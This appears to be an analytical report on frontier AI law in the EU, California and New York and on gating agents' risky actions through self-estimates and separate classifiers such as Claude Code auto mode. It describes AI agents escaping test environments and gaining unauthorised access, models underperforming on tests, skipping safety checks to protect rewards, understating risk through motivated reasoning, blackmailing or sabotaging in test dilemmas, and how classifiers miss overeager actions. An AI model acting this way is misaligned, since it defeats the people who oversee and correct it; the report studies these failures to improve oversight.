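New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments, which she signed in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also mentions pressure from the technology industry.

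The amended Act closely follows SB 53. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that it omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts. In those audits, someone other than the developer would have checked whether it had followed its own plan. New York could still add some rigour, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

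| | EU (Article 55 and the Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ calculations, or designation | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Duty to test | Yes | Only what the developer's framework promises | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| Form of estimate | Probability and severity, in numbers or words | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
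| Outside evaluators | Yes, with two exceptions | Optional | Optional |
| Who sees the results | AI Office, with a summary for the public | Public and state, in summary | Public and state, in summary |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ enough to change a developer's decision. Suppose a company with a turnover of $20 billion is considering a test that costs $2 million. The test has a 10% chance of revealing a danger and delaying a release, which would cost the company another $100 million, so testing costs $12 million on average. If skipping the test risked only a single penalty of $1 million, the company would skip it even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum would be $600 million, which would make testing the cheaper choice if the chance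 of incurring that fine were above 2%.

### Enforcement and the research exemption

The Commission gained its powers to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). The EU has also postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

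The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

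The law's first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

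By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

It isn't clear that Article 55 covers either incident. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act sets out which general-purpose models count as having systemic risk, but the Act's definition of such models, in Article 3(63), excludes those that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think the law therefore doesn't cover testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

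The wording supports both readings. Article 55 explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if development were exempt. But the definition suggests that the article does not yet apply to a model still in development. If the lawyers are right that development is exempt, a developer could use its most capable model for research for months without a legal duty to look for its dangers. California's law does cover internal use, but mainly by requiring the developer to describe its approach and report the assessments it makes.

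### What developers do themselves

Some developers review their models earlier than the law clearly requires. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases and a review both before a model moves from research to use by staff and before its release. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Safety cases look promising as a remedy for strategic ignorance because missing evidence counts against the model. A developer that skips an important test has a weaker case, much as a supplier of chip-making equipment can't ship it without knowing who will use it. But this works only if the reviewer is willing to reject the case. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main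 safety policy, a board committee oversees these decisions.

Anthropic publishes its risk judgements under its own policy. In November 2026 it judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of two thresholds for biological and chemical risk, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic had already treated an earlier model as reaching the lower threshold, in its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). That is some evidence that a developer's own assessment can produce an unwelcome answer, but it doesn't show how often a developer misses a danger or decides not to run a test.

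Critics commonly object that developers choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide whether they have passed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as foundational but limited, and questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The European Code gives regulators more to examine, but it also lets developers set the thresholds.

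Developers reply that the science is changing too quickly for fixed rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian requirements. It defends having a separate internal policy partly because that policy should advance the science and reflect the company's evolving practices. The Code also acknowledges that finding the best methods remains a challenge. When reports in 2025 suggested that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

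Developers know their models best, which is a good reason to let them design many of the tests. It is a weaker reason to let them choose the thresholds, because how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable depends on the interests of everyone who might be harmed, and developers have no special expertise in that.

OpenAI's use of two documents also matters because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its published framework. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond its current legal obligations. Keeping them out of the document it wrote for regulators may let OpenAI abandon them without a penalty. An innocent explanation is that companies will try stricter practices more readily if each one doesn't become a legal duty.

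### How a developer could game these duties

A developer deciding whether to look for a danger has the same options as the storage agent, plus lawyers to advise it. The American laws are easier to avoid than the European rules because a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ calculations doesn't trigger them, however dangerous it is. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, so the main way to avoid the rules is to keep the model in research.

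A developer can also avoid using outside evaluators through the Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models. It can compare a new model with any model that reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, even if nobody fully assessed the older one. The new model qualifies if it scores about the same or lower on some simple benchmarks and has no "known differences" that could foreseeably make it more dangerous. The word "known" brings back part of the awareness-based standard, because a developer that hasn't looked closely at the new model will know of fewer differences. The Code reduces this problem by also excluding models that the developer has other reasonable grounds to think are riskier. The exemption is also of little use for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors.

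A sham inquiry is probably a bigger problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a test of dangerous skills, and the developer's threshold is a score of 50%. If the developer gives the model one attempt at each task, it can truthfully report a score of about 10%, well below the threshold. But an attacker who could try each task ten times and recognise a correct answer would solve about 65% of them, since the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

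An expert at the AI Office could catch this, because the report must explain how the developer ran the test and tried to bring out the model's abilities. Flaws that affect only some attempts are harder to find, because the developer has to include only five random samples from each relevant test. If the model deliberately underperformed in one attempt out of ten, five samples would have a 41% chance of including one of those attempts. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 50 would raise the chance to over 99%, though someone would still have to recognise the underperformance. In California and New York, the developer publishes only a summary, so outsiders would find it much harder to spot either kind of flaw.

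A developer can easily understate a risk when the law accepts words instead of numbers. If it thinks a risk has risen from 1% to 5%, it can keep calling the risk "unlikely" without lying. It can also move the threshold, but the Code requires it to record and explain every change to its framework, so the AI Office can at least see a self-serving change. Asking for a probability range as well would make risks harder to understate and let the AI Office later compare the estimate with what happened.

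Outside evaluators can't find much if the developer controls what they see. A developer might give them a heavily safeguarded version of the model, or only a few days with it. The Code requires developers to give adequate access and to describe that access to the AI Office. The exception for developers that can't find evaluators looks easier to abuse, since a developer could start looking late or offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. The developer would have to justify relying on the exception, but only after deciding how hard to search. How developers choose and pay their evaluators is a further problem.

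Developers are least supervised before they release a model. A developer might test thoroughly for the report it sends the AI Office but hardly test at all while hundreds of its own agents are using an unreleased model. Incident reporting is supposed to help, but the deadlines in the Code begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. It then has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that keeps poor logs may not learn of its model's involvement for months, or at all.

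The Code partly deals with this by requiring developers to track incidents and monitor how people use their models. Regulators could go further and count the deadline from when adequate logs would have revealed the model's involvement, whether or not the developer kept them. Under this reason-to-know standard, a developer would no longer gain time by keeping worse records.

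## Making the agent estimate risk before it acts

European law requires a developer to assess its model, but an agent built on that model may later take thousands of risky actions that nobody examines individually. An operator can require the agent to write down, before any consequential action such as deleting data or sending money, what could go wrong, how likely that is and how much damage it would do. A gate then allows the action only if the agent's own estimate of the risk is below a threshold.

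Suppose the storage agent's operator sets the threshold at an expected loss of 5. An honest agent that hasn't checked the volumes has to report a 10% chance of losing 500, which is an expected loss of 50. The gate blocks the deletion and the agent gets 0. If the agent checks first and the volumes turn out to be unused, the expected loss falls to zero and it can delete them. Checking is worth 8 to the agent, so it checks. Its uncertainty now counts against the deletion instead of helping it, as it did under an awareness-based standard.

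A fixed threshold still lets the agent skip some worthwhile checks. If the chance of live use is 0.5%, the expected loss is 2.5 and the agent may delete without checking, although a check that costs 1 would prevent an average loss of 2.45. The operator can address this by also requiring the agent to run any available check that costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. As with monitoring, the storage system should decide which actions need an estimate.

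The design works only if agents look for risks when they have the chance and then report them honestly.

### Whether models choose to look

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI models choose to find out about a risk. It tests them on SAFE, a set of 900 scenarios in which the model plays a professional about to deploy an AI system, such as a clinical director with a new emergency triage assistant. The model can inspect safety evidence first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a halted project earns nothing. If the model inspects, it learns what the evidence shows and then chooses whether to halt, proceed, or proceed with a partial fix.

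The scenarios cover healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery. In each field, Tafveez varied four things:

- the chance that an inspection would find a problem (10%, 40% or 70%)
- the severity of the problem, from a mislabelled setting in a file to systematic bias against a protected group
- the cost of inspecting, which was 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a warning that asking for the evidence would trigger a mandatory review that might cancel the project
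- the form of the evidence, which was a named report, a report that might exist somewhere in the records, or a collection of old records with no particular report in it.

Tafveez ran every scenario five times with each of four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often they inspected. The last column comes from a separate test on 50 scenarios, in which all four models inspected every time when inspection was free and finding a problem had no consequences.

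| Model | Overall | Negligible problems | Severe problems | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem | 60-point cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% | 72% |

Severity and cost strongly affected the models' decisions. Probability had a much smaller effect, at most 21 percentage points, even though nearly all the models' explanations described weighing expected costs and benefits. Changing the form of the evidence left the decision unchanged in 74–97% of matched scenarios.

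Models that checked for risks usually acted sensibly on what they found. When a finding called for a halt, both Claude models always halted, GPT-5.5 halted 94% of the time and o3 88%. But when o3 and GPT-5.5 chose a partial fix, more than 90% of their explanations for doing so were too vague to check later, according to the model that Tafveez used to classify them. (Human annotators agreed with that model on 68% and 81% of explanations at this stage, so the figure is approximate.) An operator whose gate accepts promised precautions should therefore require the agent to name a specific one, such as a backup that exists before the deletion starts.

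### When skipping earns more points

Some of the skipping was simply the better choice, given the points on offer. Suppose an undetected problem always makes the deployment fail. If the chance of a problem is p, skipping the inspection is worth

100(1 − p) − 150p = 100 − 250p.

A model that pays c to inspect, and halts if it finds a problem, gets

100(1 − p) − c.

Inspecting is therefore worthwhile only if c is below 150p. That limit is 15 points when the chance of a problem, p, is 10%, 60 when it is 40% and 105 when it is 70%. A model that maximized expected points would skip inspections costing 30 or 60 points when p is 10%. It would be indifferent at a cost of 60 when p is 40%, and would inspect in the other nine combinations of cost and probability.

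The assumption is too strong for minor problems such as a mislabelled setting, which isn't worth losing 30 points to discover. SAFE's prompts give the chance that an inspection will find a problem, but not the chance, q, that the problem will make the deployment fail. Including q changes the limit to p(250q − 100), so inspecting is never worth losing points for when q is below 40%. If only the two higher levels of severity caused failures, a model that maximised its points would inspect in between 38% and 54% of the scenarios that state a numeric deduction for inspecting, depending on what it did when inspecting and skipping had equal expected value. o3 inspected in 48% of scenarios overall, so the model that skipped most may also have come closest to maximising its points. Opus 4.8 inspected far more often than a model maximising its points would.

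The weak response to probability is harder to excuse. Under the same assumption, raising p from 10% to 70% should increase inspection by 25 percentage points on average, but it rose by only 13 to 21 points in the three models whose inspection rates had room to rise. The shortfall is larger in individual decisions. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped inspection and raised the stated chance of a problem to 70%, enough to justify inspecting at any of the numeric costs if the problem would cause a failure. This changed 9% of o3's decisions, 19% of GPT-5.5's, 30% of Sonnet 4.6's, and 66% of Opus 4.8's. Some of the cases probably involved minor problems, where skipping was still right.

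Most of these models gave little weight to probability in their own decisions, which is a problem for a gate that multiplies probability by damage. The agent should supply the two numbers separately and let ordinary software multiply them. An operator can also reduce skipped checks fairly easily by making them free to the agent. When Tafveez removed the cost of inspecting from cases where a model had skipped it, 91% to 100% of the decisions changed.

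### Did the models avoid knowing?

Tafveez also tested whether models avoid information so that they don't have to act on it. Some versions of the same 50 scenarios added a duty to fix any problem before deployment and warned that this might delay or cancel the project. Inspection was still free, but o3's inspection rate fell from 100% to 40% and Sonnet 4.6's fell to 90%. The other two models kept inspecting every time. When Tafveez removed the warning but kept the duty, the rates for o3 and Sonnet 4.6 rose to 86% and 96%. Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly protecting the reward for deployment rather than avoiding the duty, and counts this as evidence against strategic ignorance.

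That conclusion depends on a narrow definition. In 60% of these runs, o3 turned down free information, mainly when finding a problem could make it lose the project. The storage agent turns down a free check for the same reason, which is strategic ignorance even if no duty is involved.

The classifier labelled none of the models' explanations for skipping as strategic ignorance, but its test was strict: an explanation had to present not knowing as useful in itself, as in "I'd rather not know". The classifier checked for this before considering any other label, so it didn't miss cases by assigning them another label first. But a model can avoid information for strategic reasons without saying so, and Tafveez accepts that the explanations don't settle what happened inside the models.

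In other conditions, a duty to fix problems made models inspect more often. When models lost 60 points for inspecting, adding the duty raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to around 50% and Opus 4.8's from 72% to over 90%. Tafveez suggests that such language may make inspection seem like part of the procedure. This is encouraging for a compulsory self-estimate, because the requirement itself may prompt some models to inspect.

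SAFE does not test the incentive that rewards the storage agent for ignorance. If a deployment fails, the model loses 150 points whether or not it inspected, which resembles strict liability. No scenario lets the model escape a penalty by not knowing. The prompts also tell the model that it can inspect and what it would lose by doing so. An agent in the middle of a long task gets no such reminder, so it may inspect less often than these models did.

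### Knowing about a danger and acting safely

An agent that has the relevant facts may still not use them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* with nine models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They ran agents in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the agent's tools, and kept 328 runs in which an agent did something risky. They then built three tests from these runs.

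In the first test, each model read a short summary of an agent's run and said whether the action was risky. In one summary, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Every model recognised more than 98% of the risks. In the second test, the models judged the full record of each summarised run, including the user's instructions and every command, and recognised only 78% of the risks on average. The third test put each model in the agent's position just before the risky step and let it continue. On average, the models acted safely in 13% of these runs, and no model did so in more than 26%.

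The results probably exaggerate the gap between knowledge and action. All 328 runs came from cases in which some agent had already behaved dangerously, so a low rate of safe behaviour was likely. To pass the third test, a model also had to get the highest of four possible safety scores. The right answer to the first two tests was always yes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Those tests measure how often a model misses a risk, but not how often it raises a false alarm.

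The fall from over 98% to 78% is more convincing, because a habit of saying yes would have raised both scores. These models could state a general rule about deleting files and still fail to notice when a particular command broke it. In the older models, the gap between spotting a risk and acting safely didn't shrink as general ability rose. The newer models in SAFE responded well to serious problems, but they received a plain description of each problem and didn't have to find it in a long record.

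Tang and colleagues used the gap to design a critic. After the agent proposes an action, a second copy of the same model rewrites the record as a general summary, like those in the first test. A third copy, the critic, reads the summary and objects if it finds a risk, and the agent then tries again. In one case, an agent was about to share a user's financial data. The critic flagged the range of dates when it worked without a summary, but with one it objected that the user hadn't agreed to share sensitive information.

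Averaged over the eight models tested this way, 14% of runs were safe with no special instructions, 45% with safety guidelines in the prompt and 69% with the critic. The critic helped GPT-4o-mini most, raising its share of safe runs from 27% with the guidelines to 72%. DeepSeek-R1 gained only nine points because the guidelines had already brought it to 69%. With the critic, the agents' helpfulness scores were about the same as with the guidelines and higher than with no special instructions, so the critic wasn't just blocking everything. One round of criticism produced most of the benefit.

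The critic has no information that the agent lacks. It probably does better because it only has to judge the action, while the agent also has to finish the task. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding for six older models answering multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and a refusal scored 0, so a model should have answered only if it was at least 89% confident.

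When the prompt only stated these rules, the models averaged −3.47 points per question on a set of hard science questions. A single prompt that took them step by step through the answer, their confidence and the calculation raised the average only to −3.43. Making a separate call to the model for each step raised it to −1.31, a large improvement but still below the 0 that refusing every question would have scored.

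The models could do the calculation when it was their only task. In another version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could only lose points. The models refused between 6% and 42% of the science questions on these terms. When Wu and colleagues offered the same terms as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93–99% of the time.

A form that the agent fills in halfway through a task resembles the step-by-step prompt that barely helped. The operator should instead ask for the estimate in a separate call that contains the facts and the proposed action but no instruction to complete the task. This approach has a drawback when the penalty for mistakes is small. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, the separate calls made the models slightly too cautious and lowered their scores.

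### Why self-estimates run low

Separate calls help an agent that is distracted by its task, but they may not help if training has rewarded the model for reporting low risks. The storage agent gets 8 if it checks the volumes and 10 if it reports a 0.5% chance of live use and deletes them without checking. Understating the risk therefore gains it 2, as much as skipping the check did before the operator installed the gate. It can get the same result by reporting a loss of 20 instead of 500, or by leaving live use off its list of dangers.

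This can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose an agent's estimates for the same deletion vary from one attempt to the next, and one in five is low enough to pass. Those attempts earn 10 and the rest earn nothing, so training strengthens whatever produced the low estimates. After enough rounds, the agent will consistently underestimate the risk.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, observed a similar process in Llama 3 8B, a small language model. In one experiment, they rewarded it for recommending a gamble over a safe option, then told it to prefer safe options and to reason through that instruction before answering. The longer they had trained the model, the more often it recommended the gamble anyway, and the more it distorted the instruction to justify doing so. The same effect occurred in reverse when they rewarded caution and then asked for risk-taking.

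They call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours, and it increased in all five of their experiments. In one case, a model they had rewarded for fulfilling harmful requests argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so lead to social change. A larger model scored how motivated the reasoning was. In a sample of 50 cases, 46 of its scores were within one point of a researcher's on a five-point scale.

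The experiments involved one small model and fewer than 240 training examples at a time, so a large model with much broader training may behave differently. But a gate creates a similar conflict, since training rewards the agent for finishing tasks and the operator then tells it to be careful. Howe and Carroll also point out that a model's written reasoning can accurately record how it reached its answer and still mislead the reader, if the reasoning was motivated. In that case, training the agent to be honest about its reasoning would not correct a risk estimate that was too low. Models can also learn to hide their reasoning if training penalises what it contains.

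The reasons a model gives also don't always match the factors that changed its decision. When a model had declined to look through old records, Tafveez offered it a named report instead. Offering the report changed 48–80% of the decisions, but only 20–68% of the new explanations mentioned it. When Tafveez raised the chance of a problem, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in more than nine out of ten explanations but changed its decision in only three out of ten cases. Tafveez chose these cases because the decisions seemed likely to change, and a new number is easier to mention than a new presentation, so the mismatch matters more than the exact rates.

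An operator can use the same method to test for shading. The reward for deleting a volume does not affect whether the volume is in use, so if an agent's risk estimate falls when the operator raises the reward from 10 to 50 and changes nothing else, the agent is shading. The operator should also test whether the estimate rises when a larger share of old volumes turn out to be in use, because an agent that always writes 0.5% would pass the first test but fail this one.

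Another possibility is to look for motivated reasoning in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses activations to detect motivated reasoning both before and after the model writes out its reasoning. Such methods may become more important as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, because a model that can do this could choose an action first and write the risk estimate afterwards. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

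Self-estimates are still useful, but mainly when they are high. An agent that reports a 10% chance of disaster from a deletion is then barred from making it, so the report is believable. A low estimate could come from either a safe agent or one that understates risk. The operator can therefore let a self-estimate block an action or trigger a further check, but shouldn't let a low one override a warning from another source. Low estimates need outside support, for example from the separate classifiers that some developers already run, or from scoring rules that reward accurate forecasts.

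### Whether training to inquire carries over

An operator can't put a gate in front of every action, so it would help if agents looked for risks without being told to. Training an agent to check the usage records before it deletes a volume would be of limited use if it still closed a customer's account or revoked a password without checking anything.

Research on other kinds of misbehaviour suggests that the effect of training depends on what the examples teach. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and the ethics of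 the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

In a third set of examples, users described their own ethical problems and the AI gave them careful advice, but the AI faced no dilemma itself. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour about as much as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

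Kutasov and colleagues also describe a problem with training that resembles the test too closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An agent trained on scenarios like SAFE's would probably learn to choose "inspect" in SAFE, and the developer would lose a useful test without knowing whether the agent looks for risks elsewhere. It seems better to train the agent to explain to people in many kinds of work why they should check before doing something irreversible, and then test it with tools it has never used.

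Researchers at Anthropic disagree about how well alignment training carries over to new contexts. Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

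These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measured, so their agents could try many methods and keep the ones that worked. Developers have far fewer ways to measure an agent's failure to look for risks. SAFE measures this failure when someone offers the model a check, but developers would also need tests in which the agent has to realise that a check exists.

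The reward for finishing tasks may be a bigger obstacle. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their training lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but that round was also meant to make the model less harmful. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if the training tasks encouraged it. A storage task that gives a reward of 10 for skipping a check and 8 for running one encourages such exploitation, and good habits from earlier training might not last through thousands of repetitions.

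A developer can change those rewards. Suppose the developer adds back whatever reward the agent loses by checking, and gives it 10 for leaving live volumes alone as well as for deleting unused ones. Checking and skipping the check then both earn 10, so even a small penalty for deleting live volumes makes checking the better choice, provided the penalty applies whether or not the agent knew they were live. The developer would have to confirm that the volumes were in use, because otherwise the agent could earn 10 by inventing a reason not to delete them.

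## Giving the estimate to a separate model

An operator who can't trust an agent's low risk estimates can get estimates from a separate model, called an external estimator. When the agent proposes an action, such as a command to delete a storage volume, the software that would run the command holds it until the estimator scores the risk. If the score is below the threshold, the software runs the command. Otherwise it blocks the command and tells the agent why, or asks a person to decide.

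This gate removes the reward for ignorance because the estimator scores the action whether or not the agent requests an estimate. The storage agent previously gained 2 by skipping its check. With the gate, any volume that the estimator identifies as live is kept, even if the agent knows nothing about it.

The estimate has to be compulsory, because agents often don't ask for one. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models access to a second model that predicts the consequences of a proposed action. When consulting it was optional, the agents did so in 25–47% of runs on digital office tasks and in 0–16% of runs on simulated household tasks. When a gate checked their actions automatically, all four models followed the safety rules better on the digital tasks, scoring 3 to 10 points higher out of 100. Results on the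 household tasks were mixed, and the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for only one of the four models.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before doing either. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that people who see so many requests stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a separate classifier model decides instead. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

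Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can read and search files without the classifier's approval, because these actions change nothing, and can run specific commands that the user has already allowed. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits through version control. The classifier judges everything else, including other shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a user's own rules that forbid an action or require a human decision apply first.

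The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

Both stages check whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a project). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Auto mode is designed to block such a deletion because the request was vague and the damage would be irreversible.

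The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the agent owns what it is trying to delete. In the storage agent's case, the classifier would receive the command but not a claim such as "I have confirmed that these volumes are unused."

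Anthropic also hides the results of the agent's commands from the classifier, because they may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. In tests, adding the agent's messages and the results made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. When shown only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Under this design, the classifier doesn't receive a usage record that the agent has opened, so it can judge whether the user asked for a volume to be deleted but not whether another team is using it. An operator like the storage agent's would need to send the record to the estimator directly from the storage system. Anthropic has since added some information of this kind. The classifier now receives a project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes to it.

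### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test cases | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. The 17% miss rate for these actions is the most relevant figure for strategic ignorance, because they come from ordinary work. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

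In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) separately stress-tested auto mode with requests that left the task's target or scope unclear.

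Even a low false alarm rate adds up because agents take many actions. If an agent sends 200 harmless actions to the classifier and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 55%. Auto mode makes false alarms tolerable by returning the reason for the block to the agent, which can then look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to a person, or ends the run if no one is available.

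Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't measure how many of those blocks were correct.

### Are people better at it?

The obvious alternative to a separate model is a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

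The testers added little even as a second check. They rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Fatigue was part of the problem, as testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The study probably underestimates people. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake wouldn't have hurt them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch than real overeager actions, where it has to work out what the user agreed to. The drop from a 17% miss rate in March to 11% here is therefore not good evidence that auto mode improved.

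Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work.

People seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of its proposed plans. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety, but an operator should probably still send people a few consequential decisions, with enough context to judge them, instead of a stream of single commands. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, and according to Vorwerck, one Gusto engineer does so. Someone who turns on manual review for one risky job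 is likely to be more alert than someone approving a fiftieth routine command.

### What a miss rate costs

Suppose the storage agent's operator installs an estimator that costs 1 per proposed deletion and has a miss rate of m. If it never raises a false alarm, deleting the unused volumes is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The live volumes that it misses cost 0.1 × 490 × m = 49m. The total for everyone is

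9 − 1 − 49m = 8 − 49m.

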